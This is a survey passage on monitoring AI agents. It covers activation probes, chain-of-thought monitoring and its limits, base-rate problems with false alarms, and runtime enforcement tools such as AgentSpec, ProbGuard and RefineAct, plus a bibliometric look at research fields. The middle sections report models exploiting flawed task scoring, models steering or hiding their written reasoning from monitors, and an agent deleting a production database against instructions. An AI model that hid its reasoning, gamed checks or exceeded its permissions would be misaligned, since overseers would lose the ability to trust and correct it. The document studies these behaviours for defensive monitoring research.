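A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Formal methods researchers had built monitors on the activations of smaller networks some years earlier.

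Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on Beam, the large language model of their company, Reflection AI. At every token t it performs three steps:

1. It compresses the activations from selected layers into a shorter list of features, z(t).
2. It updates a running summary, u(t), from the previous summary u(t − 1) and the new features z(t).
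3. It computes a harm score p(t) = σ(w·u(t) + b). Here w and b are learned, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The one-bit monitor for policy A works similarly, but its engineer knows what the bit means. By contrast, training determines what the entries of u(t) represent, and nobody has written their meaning down.

The probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent traces, many of which came from an automated attacker that tried to get models to help with hacking. A language model split each conversation into chunks and labelled them by working through a fixed graph of questions about the company's policy. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same result. This resembles the three-valued verdicts of runtime verification,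 except that the branches are possible readings of a policy instead of possible continuations of a trace. The probe can't be scored on unlabelled chunks, so the results below cover only cases that were clear enough for the labelling model to settle.

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless traces. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. This gap probably overstates the advantage of activations over text, because the probe was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%.

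A practical drawback of probes is that each one fits a single model. OpenAI trains separate activation classifiers for every model because the patterns differ. Many developers still back up a probe with a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that uses the probe's score to settle clear cases and sends those scoring between two thresholds to a prompted language model, which takes more compute. Moving the thresholds closer together reduces the compute needed because fewer cases fall between them.

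### Reading the chain of thought

A judge can read the monitored model's chain of thought as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch it exploiting flaws in how its coding tasks were scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

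About forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations then explained why monitoring a model's chain of thought works, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argue that models must reason in text on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones.

The argument from necessity starts with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token upward through a fixed stack of layers, and later layers can't send results back down to earlier ones. This limits how many sequential steps of reasoning the model can complete before it writes the next token. To reason for longer, it has to write an intermediate result as text and process that text from the bottom of the stack. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought. This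 doesn't guarantee that people can understand the chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues believe they usually can, because models learn from human writing and keep using words in roughly the way humans do.

The argument from propensity is that a model's reasoning often reveals its intentions even when it doesn't need to. One of the paper's examples, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", could have come from the email and payments assistant. Developers reward a model for its final answers and mostly don't reward or penalize its reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

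Korbak and colleagues are frank about the limits. The text may leave out part of the reasoning, including the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning. A transfer that violates policy A is a single tool call, so the argument from necessity offers little protection there, whereas a check of the log catches it every time. They also list developments that could make reasoning less readable:

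- much more training that rewards only correct results
- training that grades the reasoning itself
- indirect pressure, for instance from rewarding answers that look good
- new architectures that reason internally without writing text

### Measuring whether the reasoning is readable

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning (legibility) and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer (coverage). A language model scored both from 0 to 4. The researchers used hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions and kept only correct answers, so the models must have done the necessary reasoning, whether or not they wrote it down. Five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. When the researchers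 scrambled the text or deleted steps, the scores fell as they should. These results show that models reasoned readably about exam questions in 2025. They are weaker evidence about misbehaviour, which the test did not involve, and Emmons and colleagues present the test as a complement to tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

A more direct approach is to change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor notices the effect. "Monitorability" in this literature means how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it observes, which differs from the logical property discussed in the previous section. Suppose researchers slip a hint into a question. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the following score:

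score = min(F / R, 1), with R = (S₁ − S₀) / S₁

S₁ and S₀ are the success rates with and without the hint, and F is the share of successful runs with the hint in which the monitor attributes the answer to the hint. If the hint raises success from 40% to 80%, R is 0.5, meaning half of the successes with the hint are due to it. A monitor that attributes the answer to the hint in 30% of those successful runs scores 0.6. But a monitor that always attributes the answer to the hint gets a perfect score, because the formula doesn't penalize false alarms.

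OpenAI uses a measure that avoids this fault. It multiplies the share of true cases flagged by the share of other cases not flagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's tests include prompts with hints, maths problems with few possible routes to a solution, and coding tasks in which the model might cheat. On average, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty. Monitors given only the model's actions did better than before, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

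Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity. OpenAI cites British government tests suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers worry about models that behave differently when watched, so OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires, so this part of the 2025 argument still holds.

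Astra's architecture may or may not explain the increase in control. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers and can therefore reason for longer without producing text. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and states in its system card that architecture doesn't explain the increase. A new architecture also doesn't necessarily reduce monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one, and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, despite its shorter chains of thought.

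Comparisons between companies are harder. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as more difficult to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish five indicators. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some relevant measurements, but the companies use different tests and none publishes all five indicators.

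### When harm is rare

A monitor can have low error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor misses 5% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are real. The table compares this monitor with two others, one with the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage coding classifier and one that raises a hundred times fewer false alarms.

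| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's rates | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Far fewer false alarms | 5% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time, while the monitor in the example is right only about 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and reported a second measure that accounts for how common each kind of case is.

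A person who spent one minute on each of the 10,094 alarms would need about 168 hours to check them all and would find 95 harmful actions. A second, independent monitor with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged actions, would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But two language models may well misread the same text in the same way, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

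The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* calls high false-alarm rates impractical because they would overwhelm any more resource-intensive check that follows. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system responds by having the model try again, which causes little disruption. OpenAI's response to alarms from its activation classifiers also causes little disruption. The system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and a user whose request was harmless only has to wait for the text to resume.

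## How has software engineering monitored agents?

Software engineers usually monitor an agent by adding checks to the ordinary code around the model, a technique they used on other programs long before agents existed. The simplest check is an assertion, a statement that must be true when the program reaches a given line. If it is false, the program stops with an error. A contract attaches such statements to a function. The precondition must hold when the function starts, and the postcondition when it finishes. For example, an engineer could write the one-bit monitor for policy A by hand, without temporal logic. The assistant's transfer function would have the precondition "the user has not revoked access", and the code would check it by reading a variable that the revoke button sets.

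Stopping with an error is a poor response in an aircraft or a factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which was first used to replace software in control and radar systems while they were running, even when the new software had faults. In Simplex, a complex controller operates the plant while a monitor checks the plant's state. If the plant gets too close to an unsafe state, a simple, trusted controller takes over.

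*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program's answer. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

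A flight controller is harder to check because nobody may be able to tell whether a given command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. The Boeing 777 similarly backs up a sophisticated new controller with one derived from the control laws of the older 747.

None of this depends on how the complex component works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot and a neural network among the possible primary controllers. This independence is largely why software engineers could start work on agents without settling the other two fields' theoretical questions, such as which properties are monitorable in general or whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They needed only a place in the code to intercept an action, a function that checks it and returns true or false, and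 a safe action to take if the check fails. They could then measure the result on a benchmark.

These methods fit language-model agents imperfectly. For policy A, refusing the transfer is always a safe fallback, but doing nothing is the wrong fallback if the rent is due, and no backup controller can recall a sent email. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting the methods to these agents an open question, because the agents' failures come from faulty probabilistic reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

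### AgentSpec: rules written in advance

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. Their opening example concerns a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there might one day be another Bob, so the rule asks for confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. A rule for policy A would look like this:

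```
rule @no_transfer_after_revocation
trigger Transfer
check access_revoked
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec evaluates `access_revoked` before the transfer runs. If the result is true, the agent's task ends. AgentSpec's three other responses are to ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the language model that it has broken a rule and let it propose something else. Asking the user would make the rule weaker than policy A, because the user could approve the forbidden transfer.

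AgentSpec has no operators for order in time, so the "after" in policy A has to go into `access_revoked`, an ordinary Python function that receives the user's instruction and the steps taken so far. Whoever writes that function has to make it track the revocation correctly, without help from AgentSpec. Because a predicate can be any Python function, policy B is easy to write down. Wang and colleagues list a predicate called `contains_sensitive_info` for messages that disclose private information. But their tests covered code, household and driving agents, so they never measured how well such a predicate works.

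For the code agent, they wrote 25 rules for 25 kinds of risk in the RedCode-Exec benchmark, which has 30 test cases for each kind. They report catching over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

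The results look clearer on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated household chores. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a hazard category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, covered 96 of the dangerous cases. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the traffic rules every time. Checking the rules' conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

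The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that the rules work on hazards somebody has already described. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in unseen cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. However, some protected only the files named in the examples, and one banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates AgentSpec at moderate risk of bias, grouping it with papers that have clear methods but curated benchmarks and no independent replication.

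### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

A monitor can enforce policy A by blocking the forbidden action at the last moment, but it must act earlier to prevent a car crash, which becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor for such cases, originally called Pro2Guard. Wang and Wei worked on it with AgentSpec's other two creators.

Their example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert picks the predicates that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then goes through recorded runs and counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

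p(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of moves out of i that the expert considers possible. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero merely because nobody has seen it yet. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The risk r(i) of ever reaching an unsafe state from i then satisfies

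r(i) = Σⱼ p(j | i) · r(j)

with r = 1 for unsafe states and r = 0 for a task that has ended safely. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe, 1 − r(i), falls below a threshold θ. If θ is 0.9 and the agent is about to leave a lit stove with a 0.86 chance of staying safe, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and Wei tested this on SafeAgentBench with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

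| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The safest setting is safe largely because the agent completes almost no tasks. Warnings seem to offer a better tradeoff, but the model can ignore them, so they aren't enforcement in Schneider's sense.

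ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. It gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also flagged every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 it flagged no safe drives and warned as much as 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. Only the results at 0.3 are much evidence of whether the monitor can tell dangerous drives from safe ones.

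ProbGuard includes a theorem on how many recorded runs are needed to estimate the risk to within a chosen error. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models needed at least 530 runs, and the driving models needed 185 to 1,016 even for a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover any of the figures above. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and present the tests as evidence of practical usefulness.

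More data would not fix a badly chosen set of states. If the assistant's predicates do not include "the user has revoked access", the model's states do not record revocations, and its estimates for policy A are wrong however many runs they are based on.

### AgentGuard and RefineAct: building the reference during the run

Both systems above need preparation before the agent starts. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposed learning the model while the agent works. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file, and each tool call adds one observed step to a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices. The program Storm repeatedly recomputes quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success and the expected number of steps to the end.

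Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard could then stop it. This would save money, but that is quite different from preventing harm. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements of whether it makes an agent safer. Developers still have to define the states by hand. A model learned during the run also has trouble predicting rare disasters, because it has little data about them until one has happened.

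RefineAct addresses a different gap, the missing specification. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database after the user had told it not to make destructive changes without permission. The instruction existed only as text in the prompt, and no program compared the agent's actions with it. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, use language models to turn each instruction into a specification:

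1. One model translates the instruction into a goal with parameters, written in the logic programming language Prolog.
2. Another model breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition, and lists dangerous patterns such as a command that deletes everything.
3. A Prolog program checks each action the agent proposes. It can approve the action, ask for the user's confirmation, send it back for revision or reject it.

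The running example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000". The derived plan has the agent check the balance and then make the transfer. If the agent proposes the transfer too early, it is told to check the balance first. But the transfer's precondition is only that the balance is known, not that it exceeds $1,000. With $600 in the account, the transfer would pass if the user confirmed it.

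The main weakness of the approach is that the checker enforces the derived specification, which may not be what the user meant. Batole and colleagues name this as a threat to their results. Other evidence suggests the risk is large. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated English into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 25% to 34% of cases.

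RefineAct nevertheless did well on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. It cut the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39% and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. On finance tasks, which are the closest to the assistant's transfers, the share of runs with a failure fell from 74% to 47%. The checker sent back 27% of proposed actions, mostly because the agent had skipped a step or declared the task finished too soon. The agent recovered in 68% of those cases. RefineAct increased the average time per task from 34 to 54 seconds.

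Part of the gain may come from better planning, because the stronger model o1 wrote the plans and the feedback specified the agent's next step. Batole and colleagues state in one place that the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and in another that it ran on o1, which makes the comparison with the unchecked agent harder to interpret. They didn't compare RefineAct with any other monitor. After three failed revisions, the agent may go ahead with its last proposal anyway, so a user who needs policy A to hold without exception couldn't rely on RefineAct.

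The rise in helpfulness is unusual. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They warn that this finding needs replication, but it suggests that the share of bad actions blocked, AgentSpec's main measure for code, does not reliably predict how many tasks end well.

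### Recording what nobody has tested

Yoav Hollander, who helped originate coverage-driven verification for computer chips, has proposed applying it to AI models. He is the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells verification tools for self-driving vehicles, so he has a commercial interest in the method.

Chip designers can't test every situation, so they map the situations that matter and record how thoroughly they have tested each one. Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment* suggests six dimensions for a similar map of a model's behaviour, including the agent's role, the severity of the situation and the kind of temptation, such as profit or self-preservation. Five values for each dimension would give 15,625 combinations. The paper suggests starting with pairs of dimensions and varying the rest at random, which leaves 375 "buckets", one for each pair of values,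 to fill.

In an illustrative table in the post, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails only 0.5% of tests, but testers have done just 23% of the tests planned for that bucket. An AI researcher tempted by reputation fails 5.2% of tests, with 95% of the planned tests done. The failure rates alone would make the chief executive look safer, even though its bucket is much less fully tested. For the email and payments assistant, one dimension could be how the user revokes access and another who requests the transfer. A developer might then discover that all the tests used the revoke button and none used a typed message. After release, the developer would monitor which buckets users' real requests fall into and adjust the tests to match.

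Labs already find failures, retrain and test again. According to Foretellix's August 2026 sequel, Hollander considers the explicit map new: with it, one failure leads to a family of new tests, and untested areas count as known risk. The proposal has no trial results, and Hollander calls it "a methodology import argument, not a result". Hollander also expects it to help less against a model that deliberately deceives its testers, and thinks the open-ended number of dimensions may be the hardest problem. Both limits seem serious for the most capable models, but tracking what has and hasn't been tested would still be useful for an ordinary assistant.

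### Was software engineering a bridge?

The four systems combine material from both fields, in a fairly consistent pattern.

| System | Main concepts | Tested on | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | runtime enforcement | RedCode-Exec, SafeAgentBench, driving scenarios | ICSE, a software engineering conference |
| ProbGuard | temporal logic, probabilistic model checking | SafeAgentBench, driving scenarios | ASE, a software engineering conference |
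| AgentGuard | runtime verification, probabilistic model checking | one worked example | AgenticSE, a workshop |
| RefineAct | contracts, refinement of specifications | ToolEmu | ASE |

Software engineers who monitor agents have taken their concepts mostly from formal methods and their agent benchmarks from machine learning. They have made little use of the monitoring methods that safety researchers developed, such as activation probes and chain-of-thought monitoring. Some of their work does rely on learned judgement. AgentSpec can prompt a language model to reconsider its action, and a language model scored RefineAct's runs.

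These systems also differ in how much they draw on runtime verification. ProbGuard uses a monitor automaton for rules with deadlines and discusses earlier probabilistic work from the runtime verification conference. AgentSpec cites research on which properties a monitor can enforce, but leaves out the temporal operators that this research is about. RefineAct has "runtime verification" in its title but cites none of that field's founding work. Later researchers who put temporal-logic monitors around agents had to add much of what these systems left out.

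Hollander's proposal went in the opposite direction, from engineering practice to alignment researchers. Hollander addressed them directly on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them publish.

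## Do venues and citations show a separation?

If two fields are separate, their members should rarely write papers together, cite each other or publish in the same places. Researchers who study the structure of science measure all three, but each measure has limits. Co-authorship misses researchers who learn from each other without writing a paper together. Citations can show influence between people who never worked together, but researchers also cite work to criticise it or to please a reviewer. Shared venues are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence, because two groups can attend the same conference and go to different sessions.

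No bibliometric study seems to have applied any of these measures to runtime verification and machine learning safety research. The closest study is about a different divide, so it is mainly useful for showing how the method works and where it can mislead.

### A measured divide: AI safety and AI ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares two groups of researchers who worry about harm from AI. The "safety" group studies robustness, alignment and long-term catastrophic risk, while the "ethics" group studies fairness, accountability and the effects algorithms already have on people.

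The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the number of all keywords it matched. By this score, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed. The study scored authors in the same way, dropped those with only one paper, and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

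Their main result is that 83.1% of the links join two authors from the same group. The figure for safety authors alone is 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. That looks odd at first, because an overall percentage normally lies between those of its parts. The reason is that a link across the divide counts once in the overall figure but lowers both of the others. For every 100 links across the divide, the percentages imply about 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors:

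- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The numbers fit this neatly only if no link involves an author with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564 people), so the divide is probably less sharp than the 83.1% figure would indicate.

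Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. When the researchers kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, regardless of their subjects.

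Co-authorship links give better evidence of a divide, though a moderate one. Chains of at most five co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

None of this can be extended to runtime verification, because the twelve venues include no formal methods or software engineering conference. Four are general machine learning and AI conferences, five are for language research, and three deal with the ethics, fairness or security of AI. Someone with ten papers at the runtime verification conference and one at a machine learning conference would have only one paper in the data, and Roytburg and Miller would have dropped that person.

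Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, which are important in research on monitoring language models. Korbak and colleagues, for example, name a conference for only 6 of their 43 references, and the rest are mostly preprints, company documents and web pages. Roytburg and Miller describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation, so it does not establish how much the two groups read each other's work.

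### Runtime verification's neighbours before language models

A classification of research papers by KTH, a university in Stockholm, gives some direct evidence of which subjects runtime verification was close to, at least until about 2017. It contains a group of 273 papers whose most typical keywords are "runtime verification", "runtime enforcement" and "runtime monitoring". "Security automata" and "edit automata", the machines from the theory of enforcement, are also near the top of the keyword list.

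KTH lists the ten other groups most closely related to this one, and none is about machine learning. They include temporal logic, model checking, bugs in parallel programs, the validation of computer chips, and attack graphs, which map how an intruder could break into a system. Of the 273 papers, 126 are labeled software engineering, 112 theory and methods, and 17 artificial intelligence. A paper can have more than one label.

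This is good evidence of where the field came from, but much weaker evidence of a separation from machine learning safety research, because hardly any such research existed yet. The 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning was then about a year old. The group is also small enough that it probably misses much of the field.

### Learned systems at the runtime verification conference

No title at the first runtime verification workshop in 2001 mentioned machine learning. The recent programmes look different. dblp's *RV 2025* lists 27 papers in that year's proceedings, and four of the titles clearly concern the monitoring or checking of learned systems:

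- one on neural certificates, which are networks trained to certify that a controller behaves safely
- one on fairness in generative AI
- one on estimating how robust language models are
- one on finding unfamiliar objects in images by monitoring a network's hidden layers

The paper on hidden layers takes up the problem that first led machine learning safety researchers to monitor models.

Three more titles, on algorithmic fairness, agents with imperfect perception, and medical image segmentation, are borderline. Another paper uses language models to write monitors but does not monitor the models themselves.

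The programme for the main conference room at Runtime Verification 2026 lists 29 papers (*Rose Innovation Hub*, 2026). Three are clearly about learned systems. One adapts shielding, a form of enforcement that blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions, to agents whose surroundings are not fully known in advance. Another is about how AI agents comply with rules. In the third, Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled use first-order temporal logic to monitor conversations with language models. Including a tool for monitoring algorithmic fairness brings the total to four.

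| Year | Papers | Clearly about learned systems | Including borderline titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27 | 4 (15%) | 7 (26%) |
| 2026 | 29 | 3 (10%) | 4 (14%) |

Learned systems have thus become an ordinary but minor topic at the conference. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and reclassifying one or two doubtful titles would noticeably change either percentage. One doubtful 2026 title is about patterns that rely on an outside "oracle" to decide their predicates. That could well be the problem behind policy B, but the title doesn't specify what the oracle is.

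A title can also wrongly suggest that a paper is about AI alignment. A search of the 2025 proceedings for work on that subject would find *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), which uses "alignment" to mean how well a probabilistic model predicts the next state of a real system. The count above excludes this paper, but a keyword filter like Roytburg and Miller's might have included it, at least at the first stage.

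The long talks that opened each day in 2026 dealt with AI much more than the papers did. Three of the four had AI or learning in their titles. H. Torfah spoke on AI-based autonomy and M. Castillo-Effen on designs for autonomous systems with learned parts. The third of these, which the programme credits to J. Tassarotti, was titled "Who Watches the Agents? Runtime Verification for Agentic AI Safety". The papers on AI agents and on language-model conversations came directly after it, so most of the conference's work on language models was presented in one morning.

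Organisers choose their main speakers, but the papers depend on what people in the field have been working on and choose to submit. The organisers had also asked for papers on language-model agents. Most likely, they want more contact with AI than the conference's authors have yet provided. Reviewers may instead have rejected such papers, but we can't tell from the programme.

Three of the eleven clear or borderline papers from the two years are about fairness, which Roytburg and Miller would class as ethics. Alamdari and colleagues also chose a conference on fairness and accountability when they presented their temporal-logic monitors to an AI audience. Some of runtime verification's contact with AI research may therefore be with the ethics side of the divide that Roytburg and Miller describe. Fairness suits runtime verification's methods reasonably well, because a monitor can estimate a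 common measure of it from observed decisions. In a bank-loan example from Henzinger and colleagues, that measure is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan.

Direct contact between researchers in the two fields looks rarer. About fifty people wrote the five machine learning safety papers discussed next, and none of them published at the runtime verification conference in 2025 or 2026. This suggests a separation, but only weakly, because most computer scientists have never published there either.

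### What machine learning safety papers cite

The reference lists of five papers on machine learning safety give a small, hand-picked sample of what the field cites. Two of the papers are broad research agendas, from 2016 and 2021. The other three, all from 2025, are about monitoring a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues discuss why monitoring works, Emmons and colleagues discuss how to measure whether the reasoning is readable, and Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* discusses how developers could use monitoring to argue that a system is safe.

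In the table, a reference counts as runtime verification if its title or venue indicates that it is about checking or enforcing a formal specification on a running system. It counts as other formal methods if its title mentions formal verification or a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs).

| Paper | References | Runtime verification | Other formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
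| The 2016 agenda on accidents | 170 | 0 | 3 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 210 | 0 | 1 |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Emmons and colleagues, 2025 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Schulz, 2025 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 503 | 0 | 4 |

The three formal works cited in the 2016 agenda are about aircraft and motorway traffic. The one cited in the 2021 agenda describes writing International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the language of a proof assistant, which is unrelated to monitoring.

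A looser rule would add eight references. Four, in the 2016 list, are about proving which states a physical system can reach, or about repairing a probabilistic model so that it meets a requirement. The other four, in the 2021 list, are about proving that small changes to an input can't mislead a classifier or a detector. This resembles formal verification, but most of the work comes from machine learning conferences. With these eight, the total would be 12 of 503 references, or about 2%, and there would still be none on runtime verification.

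### How surprising is a zero?

Runtime verification is a very small field, so a zero is less striking than it looks. In KTH's classification, the 273 papers belong to a computer science group of about 1.18 million. If the five papers had drawn their 503 references at random from that group, they would have been expected to include

503 × 273 / 1,181,119 ≈ 0.12

papers on runtime verification. If the field were really ten times as large as KTH's group, the expected number would still be only about one. The zero therefore doesn't show that safety researchers neglect runtime verification more than they neglect any other small specialty.

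A paper about monitors should cite other work on monitors far more often than chance would predict, so finding no such citations matters more where the subjects overlap. The paper by Emmons and colleagues barely overlaps with runtime verification, and it is hard to think of a result from that field that would have helped them.

The overlap is much clearer for Korbak and colleagues. They write that when a monitor flags a response, the system could block it, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review, citing a 2024 paper on controlling AI systems. Schneider's 2000 paper and the 2005 paper on edit automata had already dealt with blocking and replacing actions. Citing them would have been natural, even if it would not have changed the argument.

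Schulz falls somewhere in between. He proposes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument is that a model can't reason its way to a dangerous action without a monitor catching it. Runtime verification researchers have studied what monitors can guarantee for decades. But their guarantees depend on exact predicates, and nobody has one for whether a text contains a plan to escape from the server. Schulz could reasonably have read the formal work and found little to use.

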